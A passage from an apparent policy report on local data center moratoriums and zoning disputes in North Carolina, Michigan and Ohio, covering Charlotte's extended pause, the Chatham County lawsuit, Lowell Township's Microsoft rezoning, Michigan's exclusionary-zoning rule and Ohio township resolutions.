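A state law restricts which rules Charlotte can write during the pause. Session Law 2024-57, also known as Senate Bill 382, took effect in December 2024. It prohibits a local government from starting, enacting or enforcing a zoning change that "down-zones" property unless every affected owner consents in writing. The definition is broad. A change counts as down-zoning if it does any of these things:

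- lowers the density of development allowed on the land
- reduces the number of permitted uses
- creates a nonconformity on land outside a residential district, meaning that a lot, building or use which met the old rules no longer meets the new ones

Owners in eight districts can now build data centers by right. If the council removed data centers from the permitted uses in one of those districts, the city would need the signature of every owner there, because they would have fewer permitted uses. Keeping data centers on the list but requiring a much larger setback might not work either, because an existing data center too close to the property line would become nonconforming.

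In August, Charlotte city staff sorted the options for regulating data centers into what the city already did, could do and could not do (City of Charlotte, *Data Centers Update*, 2026). The city could not remove data centers from the districts that allow them, or require a particular cooling system, because the building code covers cooling. It could update its noise ordinance and make applicants submit plans for conserving water and energy, controlling noise and decommissioning the building. Staff thought the city would probably have to hire outside reviewers to read these plans. It is less clear what the city could do if it disliked the plans for a by-right project.

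A new definition of data centers, with tougher requirements for the most intensive ones, was the option closest to what residents wanted. Staff listed it as "under evaluation," with a warning about the 2024 law.

Other towns may have more freedom than Charlotte to pause data centers. According to Charlotte's slides, none of the twelve other North Carolina localities that had passed pauses had defined data centers beforehand. Adding a use to a code that never mentioned it arguably takes nothing away from landowners, while Charlotte would be restricting a right already in its code. Charlotte's difficulty arises partly because its code has a separate category for data centers, which Loudoun County's lacked. The distinction is less clear than the slides suggest, though. They list Chatham County among the places with no definition, but Chatham's ordinance already allowed "data processing, hosting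 and related services" by right on heavy industrial land with public water and sewer.

The 2024 law also prevents Charlotte from banning data centers outright as Harford County, Maryland, did. A ban would require the legislature to change the law or all the owners to agree.

### The task force and the extension

In August the city set up a task force to recommend policy. The plan called for 20 members. Each council member would choose one, and staff would add people from advisory bodies and business districts. The group would cover nine topics in up to seven meetings between August 14 and September 24. The first meeting fell on about day 67 of the 150, near the end of the period meant for research. If the group met through September 24, the city would have six weeks left to draft an ordinance, hold a hearing and vote.

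On September 8, a council committee backed a staff request for about nine more months to work on issues such as air pollution monitoring and noise limits, as WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026) reported. By the council's October 12 hearing, the proposed extension had grown to as much as 11 months. Turner's *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* (2026) reported that residents at the hearing wanted the pause extended, while workers wanted it lifted.

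WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026) reported that labor unions told council members the moratorium was keeping them from getting new work. Council member Danté Anderson, who voted for the extension, also called data centers an economic opportunity. But the pause allowed more than 700 MW of approved projects to go ahead, and building those will take a lot of labor, so the unions stood to lose mostly the work that would have followed. A pause of a few months would hardly affect that later work, but one lasting well over a year could lead developers to build the next campus in another county.

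Residents had worried since May about water, electricity demand, noise, heat and pollution near their homes. Council member LaWana Mayfield asked how far a data center should be from existing or proposed housing, but the 2024 law may prevent the city from requiring a minimum distance.

On October 26 the council voted unanimously to extend the moratorium until October 18, 2027, at the latest. *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (Turner, 2026) reports that council member Kimberly Owens said the council had no other option. Members said they were waiting for the state legislature, which might change local governments' powers over data centers, regulate the centers itself, or pass a proposed two-year statewide moratorium.

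Under state law, an extension requires good-faith efforts toward the goals of the original pause, plus new facts and conditions that justify more time. Charlotte can easily show effort, since it held six public sessions, convened the task force and worked with the World Resources Institute, a research organization, on a report about the effects of data centers. New facts are harder to find, because the down-zoning law was more than a year old when the pause began and the June 1 slides already mentioned at least nine data center bills in the legislature. The institute's findings would probably be a stronger basis for an extension than the legislature's delay.

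With the extension, the pause could last just over 16 months, long enough that a court might apply the closer scrutiny suggested in *Tahoe-Sierra*. If the legislature does not act before October 2027, Charlotte will have better research but will still face the same limits on what it can adopt.

### Durham's city and county pauses

Durham started with a shorter pause than Charlotte and extended it sooner. On May 4 its city council voted unanimously for a 60-day moratorium. More than 40 people spoke and none opposed it, according to a river advocate quoted in Sound Rivers' *Unanimous vote for Durham data center moratorium* (2026). The council probably chose 60 days because that is the longest pause a North Carolina council can adopt without the two weeks' notice that delayed Charlotte.

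On June 15, before the 60-day pause expired, the council extended it to twelve months, ending in May 2027. According to *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*, an account by the advocacy group Haw River Assembly, members had wanted 24 months, but the city's development ordinance capped moratoriums at a year. They also removed the cap so it would not block a later extension. The city's pause covers data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mining.

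The county followed on August 24 with a nine-month moratorium timed to end in the same month as the city's. Commissioners passed it 4–1, with Nida Allam dissenting. She objected to an exemption for smaller data centers, not to the pause itself, and many of the residents who spoke also opposed the exemption. The Research Triangle Foundation, speaking for the 400 companies in the Research Triangle Park, had asked the board to pass the measure as written.

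The argument was partly about drought. Durham had been under water restrictions since June, and the Little River Reservoir was more than twelve feet below normal. Emily Sutton, a farmer in the north of the county, told commissioners that she needed water to grow food and did not want to compete with data centers for land (Platt, 2026, *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers*).

Accounts of the exemption differ. Haw River Assembly and Platt describe it as covering any data center under 100,000 square feet. WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas that have paused data* (2026) adds that the building must use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water, and must not have diesel backup generators. If those conditions apply, the exemption is much narrower than its critics suggest. The dense 99,000-square-foot facility cooled by evaporation that Haw River Assembly warned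 of would probably not qualify. The ban on diesel would exclude many others, because diesel generators are the usual backup.

The group's broader point, that floor area is a poor measure of a data center's effects, still holds for electricity. By Bommarito's figures for large data centers, a 99,000-square-foot building would draw 20 to 40 MW, two to four times Baltimore's threshold. The group also warned that a developer could split a campus into buildings just under the limit. Montgomery County, Maryland, had closed that loophole.

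Electricity use would have been a better test, but Durham County's commissioners doubted they could use it. Larissa Williamson said the county had no enforcement powers over electricity use and did not know how it would check that an operator was drawing only the amount it had certified. Baltimore's capacity-based threshold avoids some of this problem because an inspector can judge capacity from a building's electrical equipment.

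### The lawsuit against Chatham County

Chatham County, southwest of Durham, adopted a twelve-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. The developer Eco TIP West challenged it in court on April 23, and its *Complaint* (2026) gives the company's account. The company owns more than 400 acres of heavy industrial land in an area that the county and state had designated for large factories. Part of its planned 750 MW data center was for cryptocurrency mining.

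In October 2025, the utility Duke Energy wanted proof that the zoning allowed the project. Shortly before noon on October 29, the lawyer for the company behind the project emailed the county attorney that his client would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. The county issued a zoning interpretation the same day. The next day, the planning director confirmed that the use was allowed by right because public water and sewer were available.

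Less than three months after that, on January 20, the commissioners added a moratorium to their agenda at the start of a meeting. The county manager told them it would not affect any active applications or projects. The company filed a site plan at 3:09 p.m. on February 11, and the commissioners passed the moratorium unanimously in a final vote later that day. In March the county told the company that its project was not exempt.

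In its complaint, the company challenges both the moratorium itself and its application to this project. Part of its challenge to the text is weak. The company argues that the county paused "new zoning regulation" when the law only lets it pause development approvals. But the clause, as quoted in the complaint, makes more sense as an end date, with the moratorium expiring in February 2027 or when the county approves new zoning rules.

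The company has a stronger argument about the required statements. The statute requires the county to state the alternatives and its reasons for rejecting them, but Chatham wrote that it had looked at alternatives "but found none". The company could also challenge the moratorium's length. State law limits a moratorium to the time needed to fix the problem, and the county manager had first suggested six to eight months.

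The company's most far-reaching argument relies on the down-zoning law. It contends that Chatham paused data centers to write rules ending their by-right status, and that this amounts to starting a down-zoning without the owner's consent. If an appeals court agreed, many of North Carolina's moratoriums, including Charlotte's, would be in danger.

The company seeks much less in its exemption claim. It relies on the statute's protection for good-faith spending and lists some twenty county and state permits to support its claimed $11.3 million in spending. Most of those permits date from 2022 and 2023 and cover demolition, grading, sewers and similar work. They predate the zoning letter by two years or more, and a factory on the same land would have needed many of them too. The county could fairly ask whether the company spent the money on a data center or on preparing an industrial site for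 any buyer.

By September 2026 a state judge had ruled for the developer. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* calls the decision an exemption in its headline, but its summary says the judge "rejected" the moratorium. An exemption would free only this 750 MW project and leave the moratorium in force for other developers until February 2027, while a ruling that the moratorium was invalid would free them all. Either way, a trial court's decision does not bind judges in other counties.

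Some of those counties have decided against a moratorium because of the legal risk. Sanford and surrounding Lee County warned that one would create a "legal quagmire" and updated their development rules instead. In Forsyth County, a proposed pause failed around the end of September after the county attorney raised the possibility of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). In late October, Chatham leaders joined activists in calling for a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The legislature could pass one despite the down-zoning law, since it can amend its own statutes.

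## Michigan townships and Microsoft's plan for Lowell

Some North Carolina counties decided against a moratorium because a developer might sue over it. Local boards in Michigan worried that a developer might sue them either for passing a moratorium or for rejecting a data center. State law limits their power to keep out a lawful land use, and Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, had settled a lawsuit over this in 2025. Microsoft was seeking approval for a large campus in Lowell Charter Township, outside Grand Rapids, when the township board voted against a moratorium in May 2026.

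### What Microsoft has proposed

The site is 237 acres of vacant land in the Covenant Business Park, near Interstate 96. Microsoft plans five data center buildings, a utility substation and an employee office building, according to FOX 17's *No decision reached after lengthy Lowell Township meeting*. Neowin's *Microsoft reveals itself as firm behind controversial Michigan data centre* put the investment at $500 million to $1 billion over three to five years. In June, though, the company told residents that development would take about ten years, so the total could be higher.

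Microsoft needs two zoning changes. Newsradio WOOD's *Lowell Township planners to consider Microsoft rezoning request* (2026) reported that the company has asked the township to rezone several parcels and to make data centers a permitted use in the Light Industrial district. The rezoning would be conditional, meaning Microsoft would have to keep the commitments it offers if the township agrees. The second change would also apply to other developers on any light industrial land in the township.

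Neither Microsoft nor the township has disclosed how many megawatts the campus would draw, according to Baxtel's *Microsoft*, an entry in a trade directory. Baxtel cites local reporting that the load would be roughly 50 times that of Lowell Light & Power, the city's municipal utility. Consumers Energy, which would supply the site under its large-load tariff, has signed an agreement for up to 1,000 MW that may also cover Microsoft's plans in nearby Gaines and Dorr townships.

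The company has said more about water. On display boards for a community meeting in March, Microsoft (2026) described chillers that use only air and a closed loop that carries liquid to each chip. Once the buildings are running, it expects to use water mostly for drinking, handwashing and restrooms. Cooling without evaporation saves water but usually takes more electricity, as the University of Michigan's *Data Center Guidebook* (2026) explains to local officials. The missing power figure is therefore more important under this plan.

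The boards also listed kinds of jobs, from electricians to security contractors, but gave no numbers. Microsoft's updated application includes a binding commitment not to seek property tax abatements. This has some value for local schools and fire services, but it does not cover the exemption from state sales and use taxes that Michigan lawmakers created in 2024 to attract data centers. Microsoft also committed to pay its "fair share" for electricity and infrastructure upgrades, but that promise would be hard to enforce unless the agreement defines the share.

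### Lowell votes down a pause

The dispute began before residents knew who the developer was. In December 2025, the planning commission's chair adjourned a hearing on the rezoning because more people came than the township hall's capacity of 121, according to FOX 17's *Public hearing on potential data center in Lowell postponed*. Microsoft (2026) identified itself in a letter to the township on January 2 and said it had asked the seller to pause the rezoning so it could meet residents first.

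A local group, Residents United for a Healthy Lowell, began asking for a moratorium that month. The board held a first reading of a six-month moratorium on April 20 and rejected it 5–2 on May 18. Clerk Monica Burtt, who voted for the pause, said it would give the township time to write a zoning ordinance and consider six months of comments, according to WGVU's *Tensions boil as West Michigan township rejects pause on Microsoft data center* (2026). Trustee Andy Vander Ziel gave a somewhat similar reason for voting against it, saying he was not an expert and wanted the board to bring in people who were, according to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026).

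The board then created a committee of two board members, two planning commissioners and at least three private citizens to draft an ordinance. So both sides agreed that Lowell needed rules but disagreed over whether Microsoft's application should wait for them. At the same meeting, the board approved a grant agreement for water and sewer upgrades at the business park. Most speakers had opposed the grant and supported the moratorium, and some of the audience booed and called for recalls.

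A moratorium would have given the board little more control over this project, because Microsoft could not build without a rezoning and the township could refuse it, as Charlotte's council could have refused American Tower. A moratorium would mainly have let the township wait to decide until its rules were ready.

The planning commission met for almost six and a half hours on June 8 without making a decision, and scheduled further sessions into late July, one of them with Consumers Energy. On November 16, almost exactly six months after the board had refused a six-month pause, the committee gave the board a draft ordinance of nearly 30 pages (Meyer, 2026, *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments*). The draft lists requirements that a developer would have to meet before a project could go forward, and the board still has to adopt it.

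Opponents are also trying to remove members of the township board. On June 16 the county elections commission approved seven recall petitions against Supervisor Jerry Hale and two trustees, according to FOX 17's *Effort to remove Lowell Township officials from office advances*. Three residents filed on November 10 to run against incumbents in 2027 (Meyer, 2026, *3 Lowell neighbors file to challenge township board incumbents in 2027 election*). Michigan townships normally elect their boards in presidential election years, so the 2027 races are probably recall elections.

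### How other townships split

Meridian Township, east of Lansing, unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium on May 19, the day after Lowell's vote. No developer had proposed a data center there. Supervisor Scott Hendrickson told Michigan Public that he did not think Meridian was the best place for one, but he wanted regulations in place in case a developer thought otherwise.

Mason Township, in Cass County on the Indiana border, had adopted its moratorium at a special meeting on Saturday morning, May 2. Nobody spoke during public comment, according to the minutes from Mason Township (2026), and the ordinance took effect on June 8.

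FOX 17 reported that the townships of Dorr, Zeeland, Caledonia, Cascade and Solon, all around Grand Rapids, had passed moratoriums by early June. Microsoft had already bought land in Dorr and said it was "in full support" of the pause there. A company with a ten-year building plan loses little from a short delay, and clear rules are safer for it than an approval that residents might overturn.

The board of Augusta Township, near Ann Arbor, approved a rezoning for a billion-dollar data center in July 2025, and about 90 percent of voters reversed it in August 2026, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026).

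Lowell's outright vote against a pause seems to have been unusual. Some other townships showed they were open to data centers by approving one. In October, Van Buren Township's planning commission approved the site plan for a 1 GW Google facility near the Detroit airport. In *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*, House (2026) called this approval the last major permitting hurdle. Later that month, however, officials in Delhi Township, south of Lansing, urged developers to "cease all efforts" days after the developers announced that they were exploring a site (House, 2026, *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*). The developers could still apply, and the township would then have to follow state zoning law.

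### The rule on exclusionary zoning

Michigan townships get their zoning power from the state's Zoning Enabling Act. Section 207 of the act (MCL 125.3207) bars exclusionary zoning, which means a zoning ordinance or decision may not totally prohibit a land use if there is a demonstrated need for it in the township or the surrounding area. The rule does not apply if the use is unlawful or the township has no appropriate location for it.

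A developer who sues under this rule has to show that the township prohibits data centers entirely and that one is needed. The township can dispute either point. It can argue that it rejected one site, not data centers in general, though that defense is weak if its code allows them nowhere. It can also argue that nobody nearby needs the building, since a data center mostly serves users elsewhere. Landry, an attorney who advised Saline Township, cautioned residents that the phrase "surrounding area" might include all of Washtenaw County, The Sun Times News reported.

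Saline Township has about 2,200 residents. The developer Related Digital wanted to build on 575 acres of farmland there, but the board voted 4–1 against the rezoning on September 10, 2025. Two days later the firm and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, warned that the plaintiffs might add a claim for money damages, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. Lucas mentioned a northern Michigan township that had recently lost a zoning dispute and had to pay $50 million, an outcome he called "rare, but it's not impossible".

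The board settled within weeks. A consent judgment, a settlement entered as a court order, allowed the project to go ahead from October 15. The deal includes $8 million for fire services in the area, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community investment fund, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The $14 million total is 0.2 percent of the $7 billion the project was then expected to cost.

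The 1,383 MW campus, which its developers call The Barn, will serve OpenAI and Oracle. Officials broke ground around the start of June 2026, and by then FOX 17 put the investment at $16 billion. The Sun Times News (2026) reported that when Saline's board discussed a moratorium on future industrial development earlier in the year, Landry told members that the moratorium would not stop this project.

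No court decided whether Saline had broken the law, so the case sets no precedent for other townships, but it did show them how expensive a refusal might be. Tom Hammond, the township's supervisor, agreed that residents sometimes overestimate how much power local officials have to stop data centers (Figueroa Nogueira (2026), in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*).

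This is why writing an ordinance can be safer than refusing data centers outright. If the zoning code allows them somewhere, under strict conditions, the township can turn down a bad site without prohibiting the use. Microsoft has had to ask Lowell to add data centers to the Light Industrial district. If no other district allows them, refusing both of Microsoft's requests would leave them prohibited throughout the township. The township committee's draft could fix that, whatever the board decides about Microsoft.

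### Howell Township's developer withdraws

Howell Township, between Lansing and Detroit, imposed a pause before any final decision to reject a proposed data center. The project, reportedly backed by Meta, would have covered more than 1,000 acres of farmland. Township officials estimated that it could bring in $20 million to $30 million a year. The township's planning commission voted against the rezoning in September 2025, and the county's unanimously declined to recommend it in November, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Livingston County planning commission rejects farmland rezoning for AI data center* (2025).

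The township board, which had the final say, unanimously passed a six-month moratorium on November 20. The project's opponents said an exception in one clause was so large that it defeated the moratorium's purpose, and they prepared to petition for a referendum, according to The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted* (2025).

The developers withdrew their application in December. They said the right thing to do was "to honor the current moratorium" and give the township time to write its regulations, according to Planet Detroit (2025).

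The pause probably wasn't the only reason the Howell developers withdrew, since they had lost two planning votes and might also have had to win a referendum. But it let them leave without a defeat, and it meant the board never refused the rezoning, so they had no decision to challenge in court. Saline's board had refused Related Digital's rezoning, which gave the company a decision to challenge. A pause might not have protected Saline, though, because Related Digital was willing to sue and could have challenged the moratorium instead. The Howell developers can also apply again.

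### Mason's short pause, and the long ones

The City of Mason, near Lansing and about 100 miles from Mason Township, tried to finish its rules quickly. Council member Elaine Ferris said the aim was to have regulations before a developer arrived. On January 5, 2026, the council advanced a new zoning district for data centers, called M-3, and paused development until mid-March. WKAR (2026) reported a 4–2 vote, while Power 96.5's *Mason Approves Data Center Moratorium* reported a 4–3 vote and a 90-day pause.

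Four weeks later, on February 2, the council voted 5–2 to adopt the M-3 district, according to Baldori Law (2026). Many residents had asked for a ban or a pause of up to a year. City staff replied that state law forbids "exclusionary or arbitrary" zoning. WKAR (2026) reported that the staff thought very large setbacks from homes and schools could also amount to exclusion if no site in the city could meet them. By that reasoning, a Michigan town can't get around section 207 by allowing data centers under conditions that nobody could satisfy.

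Residents gathered enough signatures to suspend the new ordinance, which left the city with weaker rules than before. City Manager Deborah Stuart said that a data center now counted as a warehouse and that the city had to "follow what's on the books". She had already received a request for utilities and another to confirm the warehouse classification, according to FOX 47 News' *Mason residents gather signatures to suspend M3 zoning ordinance*. The council repealed the M-3 district 4–2 on March 16. A noise ordinance proposed by residents was in force by July, and Ferris had to face a recall vote in November over her support for the zoning.

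A longer pause might have given the council time to win residents over, or to learn that it couldn't. Other townships have taken that time. In February, Marengo Township's *Ordinance Establishing Data Center Moratorium* (2026) set a one-year pause that the board can extend by resolution. Lyon Township chose six months in March, although one official acknowledged that residents wanted longer (Rajkovic, 2026, *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects*).

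Comstock Township, near Kalamazoo, has a one-year pause on data centers and no applications to build one. Its planning commission was working from sample ordinances in November, and staff reminded members that the township must work in good faith on rules during the pause (Public Media Network's *Comstock Township Planning Commission Advances Data Center and Solar Ordinance Work* (2026)).

Oshtemo Township, on the other side of Kalamazoo, may keep its data center moratorium even longer, through 2027. Its board gave the extension initial approval on November 24, according to Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township Moves to Extend Data Center and Energy Storage Moratoriums* (2026), and the second reading is due on December 8. If a developer sued over the extension, the township would have to explain why it could not finish its rules during the first pause.

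## Ohio townships that paused large electricity users

Ohio townships, like Michigan's, have only the powers that state law gives them. Ohio's township zoning statutes do not seem to mention moratoriums, but trustees have passed them anyway. *Ohio Moratoria* (2026), the Ohio page of Bommarito's April 2026 inventory, lists 35 entries, of which 15 are for townships, 14 for cities and 6 for villages. By late October the state had more than 100 moratoriums, according to the Marietta Times' *Village with data center moratorium won't have to consider site plan* (2026).

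Some trustees wrote about heavy electricity use in general but paused only data centers, so a steel mill drawing the same power could still apply to build.

### Why Ohio had so many

Some of the proposed projects were very large for their communities. Sprigg Township, in rural Adams County, passed a 12-month pause on March 2, 2026, after a developer proposed a data center near the former Stuart power plant. The developer projected that the data center would use 31 times as much energy as the rest of the county, according to Development Docket's *How Twenty-Plus Ohio Communities Wrote Their Own Data-Center Rules* (2026). Muhlenberg Township, south of Columbus, acted in early February after Pacifico Energy proposed a data center and a power plant there.

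Bommarito's list shows no specific project or application behind the pauses in seven of the fifteen townships. Lake Township, near Toledo, paused data centers on March 3 after a Facebook post linked a property listing to a possible data center.

Ohio has roughly 1,300 townships, each run by three trustees, so two votes are enough to pass a pause. Hubbard Township, near Youngstown, adopted a one-year pause on February 10 with two votes in favor and one abstention, according to The Vindicator's *Hubbard Township places moratorium on data centers* (2026).

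Much of southeast Ohio has no zoning, and a township without zoning has no applications to pause. Leah Curtis, general counsel for the Ohio Farm Bureau, told WOUB (2026) that such places most likely have no limit on where a data center can go. Bommarito's list describes Sprigg's pause as "voluntary", which may mean that the trustees could only ask developers to wait.

Ohio counties cannot always impose moratoriums themselves. On May 12, Richland County commissioner Tony Vero said the county had no legal authority to impose one countywide, according to Richland Source's *Richland County commissioners oppose data center plan but cannot ban them* (2026). Butler County was able to impose a six-month moratorium on June 16 because it controls zoning in six townships. All six had asked for it, according to WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026).

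Trustees also copied each other's moratoriums. Vienna Township passed a 180-day pause about a week after neighboring Hubbard, and trustee Mike Haddle said, "All I did was get their moratorium and basically copied it" (quoted by Cantwell (2026), in *Vienna places moratorium on data centers*). Providence Township, near Toledo, reused Waterville Township's language on April 15 and planned to follow Waterville's recommendations for permanent rules. Copying saves drafting work for townships with little staff, but it also spreads any drafting mistakes.

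### What the texts pause

| Township | Adopted | Length | Paused use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome | September 3, 2025 | 9 months | Data centers under federal industry code 518 |
| Ravenna | April 14, 2026 | 6 months | "Any new Data Center", with no definition |
| Montgomery | June 2026, with signing due July 1 | 2 years | Data centers with a load above 25 MW |
| Athens | August 1, 2026 | 12 months | Facilities that mainly house computers and need "substantial electrical power" |

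Ravenna Township (2026) adopted the simplest of these moratoriums. Its trustees halted the "operation/location" of new data centers without defining "data center," setting a size threshold or exempting anything. If a hospital wanted a separate building for its servers, the zoning inspector would have to guess whether the pause applied.

The City of Ravenna passed its own, more carefully worded twelve-month pause six days later. It named data centers, server farms and cryptocurrency mines so that a company could not "sneak in as something else", as Councilwoman Carmen Laudato put it. The worry was realistic, since a former General Electric site reportedly already housed a bitcoin mine with 500 servers.

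Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, defined its pause using code 518 of the North American Industry Classification System, which the federal government uses to sort businesses by what they do. The code covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, regardless of how much electricity a business uses. A small web-hosting firm could therefore fall under it, while a bank's own data center might not, because the bank's main business is banking.

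St. Albans Township, east of Columbus, proposed to exclude data centers "and related other information services" from its general business district, according to the Licking County Planning Commission's *Staff Report Z-25-29* (2026). The federal industry classification system has included libraries and archives under "other information services," so the wording could also exclude libraries, which the township presumably did not intend.

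Montgomery Township's *A Resolution Establishing a Temporary Moratorium on the Construction of Data Centers* (2026) is the clearest example of a definition by electrical load. The township is in Ashland County, between Columbus and Cleveland. Its trustees said they wanted limits on "abnormal high-energy-consumption developments", but the moratorium applies only to facilities that are used "primarily or exclusively" for digital information services and have an "aggregate monthly demand or peak load" above 25 MW. It therefore doesn't cover factories or hospitals, however much power they use.

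The load test is hard to evade because the township counts a campus as a whole, as Montgomery County, Maryland, does. It also counts power from any source, including a gas plant the developer builds on site. But 25 MW is a high threshold for a rural township. By Bommarito's figures for large data centers, a company could build somewhere between 62,500 and 125,000 square feet without reaching it.

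The trustees probably took the number from a proposed amendment to the state constitution that would ban data centers above the same load. AEP Ohio's special tariff for data centers also begins at that load, according to Ohio State University Extension.

Athens Township's *A Resolution Declaring a Temporary Moratorium on the Receipt of Applications* (2026) defines the facilities it covers by both function and power use, but gives no number for "substantial" power. The definition excludes hospitals because they don't mainly house computers, but it might cover a telephone exchange because it includes networking equipment. The trustees acted after a New York developer asked about 300 acres across the highway from Athens High School, the Athens Independent reported. The pause covers only the zoned part of the township, so it applies to that site only where the land is zoned.

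Athens planned its study better than Montgomery did. Its trustees directed the zoning commission to look at setbacks, noise, water, generators and several other subjects. Montgomery's resolution provides only that the township "may" study data centers and "may" adopt rules, which gives it little to support a two-year pause if a judge asks what it did with the time.

### Whether a township can do this by resolution

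Unlike Ohio's cities and villages, its townships "have no constitutional authority", according to the Ohio Attorney General. Some larger townships have adopted what the state calls limited home rule, but Attorney General Betty Montgomery advised in *Opinion No. 2002-032* (2002) that even those townships may amend their zoning only through section 519.12 of the Ohio Revised Code.

The township zoning process is slow. The county planning commission comments, the township zoning commission holds a hearing, and the trustees then vote. Opponents have 30 days to force a referendum by collecting signatures equal to 35 percent of the votes cast locally for governor, according to Development Docket. A developer could pay for such a petition.

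Athens Township's trustees made their pause effective immediately, without following the steps that section 519.12 requires for amending a zoning code. A developer could argue that the pause was an amendment and needed those steps. The township could answer that it had only postponed applications while it considered an amendment. It is unclear who would win.

Montgomery Township chose the safer approach, with help from the county prosecutor's office. On June 3, Trustee John Keim proposed an outright ban, Ashland Source reported, but the board settled on a two-year pause later that month. Despite its title, the resolution mainly starts the process of adding the pause to the zoning code. If the trustees signed it on July 1 as planned, the zoning commission had to hold its hearing between July 21 and August 10. The final vote and the referendum period would come after that, so a developer who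 applied in July could have argued that nothing yet prohibited its project.

WOSU (2026) reported that Liberty Township, in Butler County, preferred a permanent zoning change because moratoriums expire. This seems sensible if a township has to amend its zoning anyway.

### Cities can act faster, and can annex the land

An Ohio city can usually pass a pause as an emergency measure that takes effect immediately. Tiffin's council passed one this way on April 20, by 6–0 votes, for up to twelve months. Sunbury, north of Columbus, adopted a pause through January 31, 2027, at a single meeting on April 15. Amazon was planning a $2 billion data center there, according to WOSU's *Sunbury City Council passes moratorium on data centers* (2026).

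Cities have also taken other approaches. Cincinnati required an extra planning review for data centers in February and extended the requirement through the end of 2026. WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026) reported in July that Columbus had chosen to write regulations without a moratorium.

A city can also end a township's pause on a piece of land by annexing it. Jackson Township (2026), southwest of Columbus, voted unanimously on May 12 for a one-year pause, then told residents in a letter that it would not control land annexed by a city. Residents were pressing neighboring Grove City to adopt its own protections, but the city does not seem to have passed a moratorium. Canton Township's pause likewise did not cover data center sites that the city of Canton had already annexed.

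In Butler County, the city of Trenton sought to annex land in Madison and St. Clair townships for a hyperscale data center. Both townships objected in August, but the county commissioners make the final decision, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026).

### The Lordstown ruling

The main court test involved Lordstown, a village near Youngstown, rather than a township. Bristolville 25 Developer bought industrial land there in February 2025 and filed a site plan that October. The village council was already considering a ban and adopted it about two weeks later. On January 5, 2026, while the developer's case was before the Ohio Supreme Court, the council replaced the ban with a 180-day moratorium, which it extended by another 180 days in June.

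In late October the court ruled unanimously that Lordstown did not have to review the plan. The ruling matters for any Ohio city or village with a pause, because it shows that a developer who files first can still lose. But the case concerned the village's duty to process one application, and probably does not settle whether moratoriums are generally valid. It helps townships less, because Lordstown has home rule. A developer suing a township could still argue that its trustees lacked the power to impose a pause.

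### Petitions and bills

Conserve Ohio, the group behind the constitutional amendment, needed about 413,000 valid signatures to put it on the November 2026 ballot. It fell short in June and is now aiming for 2027, according to the News and Sentinel's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* (2026). Ohio requires signatures equal to 10 percent of the last vote for governor, so November's record turnout will make qualifying harder, according to Kasler's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The same turnout makes it harder for a developer to force a referendum on a township's zoning.

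On November 3, Ohio voters passed all 21 local questions restricting or banning data centers, according to *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (Donaldson, 2026). Getting a question onto the ballot sometimes took a lawsuit. In Trenton, residents collected 336 valid signatures for a ban on data centers above 25 MW, and the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city to hold a special election on it, according to *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (Court News Ohio, 2026).

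State lawmakers have considered both studying local control and overriding it. House Bill 646, which would create a data center study commission, passed the House 97–0 and was in the Senate by April. House Bill 392, the "Right to Compute Act", would require cities to justify ordinary zoning conditions on data centers with a "compelling governmental interest of the highest order", according to the Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What's Next at the Statehouse*. Few local rules would meet that standard. *Striking a Balance* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in March that the state should override local data center rules so that businesses face the same rules everywhere.

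Donaldson (2026) reported in *Ohio lawmakers introduce, may advance data center bill within 48 hours* that Ohio lawmakers introduced a broad data center bill in June that could have passed within 48 hours. Data centers were still on the legislature's agenda in late November. By then, a draft bill that could let data center companies seize land had leaked, Trau (2026) reported in *Leaked bill could allow Ohio data centers to seize land*.

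### Which pauses have led to rules

Few of the early pauses had clearly produced permanent rules by December. Maumee, a Toledo suburb, paused data centers on February 2 and rescinded the pause after reportedly making them a conditional use in its manufacturing districts. The village of South Bloomfield adopted a code that does not list data centers as a permitted use. It also abolished its industrial zoning category, which removed the most obvious place to build a data center and also ruled out factories that needed that zoning.

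When Jerome Township's pause began, Vugrincic (2025) reported that officials also wanted to make data centers a conditional use. Up to four projects were in the works at the time. Dayton began a 180-day pause on April 22, and by June its commission was preparing to vote on a permanent ban.

Pierce Township, near Cincinnati, has also moved from a pause towards a ban. Its trustees adopted an eight-month moratorium on February 11, when no project was pending, and extended it in September after a developer became interested in a site (WVXU, *Pierce Township extends data center moratorium*, 2026). In November they voted unanimously to have the zoning commission write a ban on data centers and nuclear power (Halloran, *Data centers, nuclear power on their way to being banned in Pierce*, 2026). The ban still has to go through the section 519.12 procedure.

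Warren County's commissioners kept their moratorium in place at the start of December while they looked at water demand and zoning standards, according to *Warren County data center moratorium remains in place following review* (Bauer, 2026). In Trumbull County, Warren Township's trustees voted 3–0 in November for a six-month pause.

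## New Jersey towns that banned data centers outright

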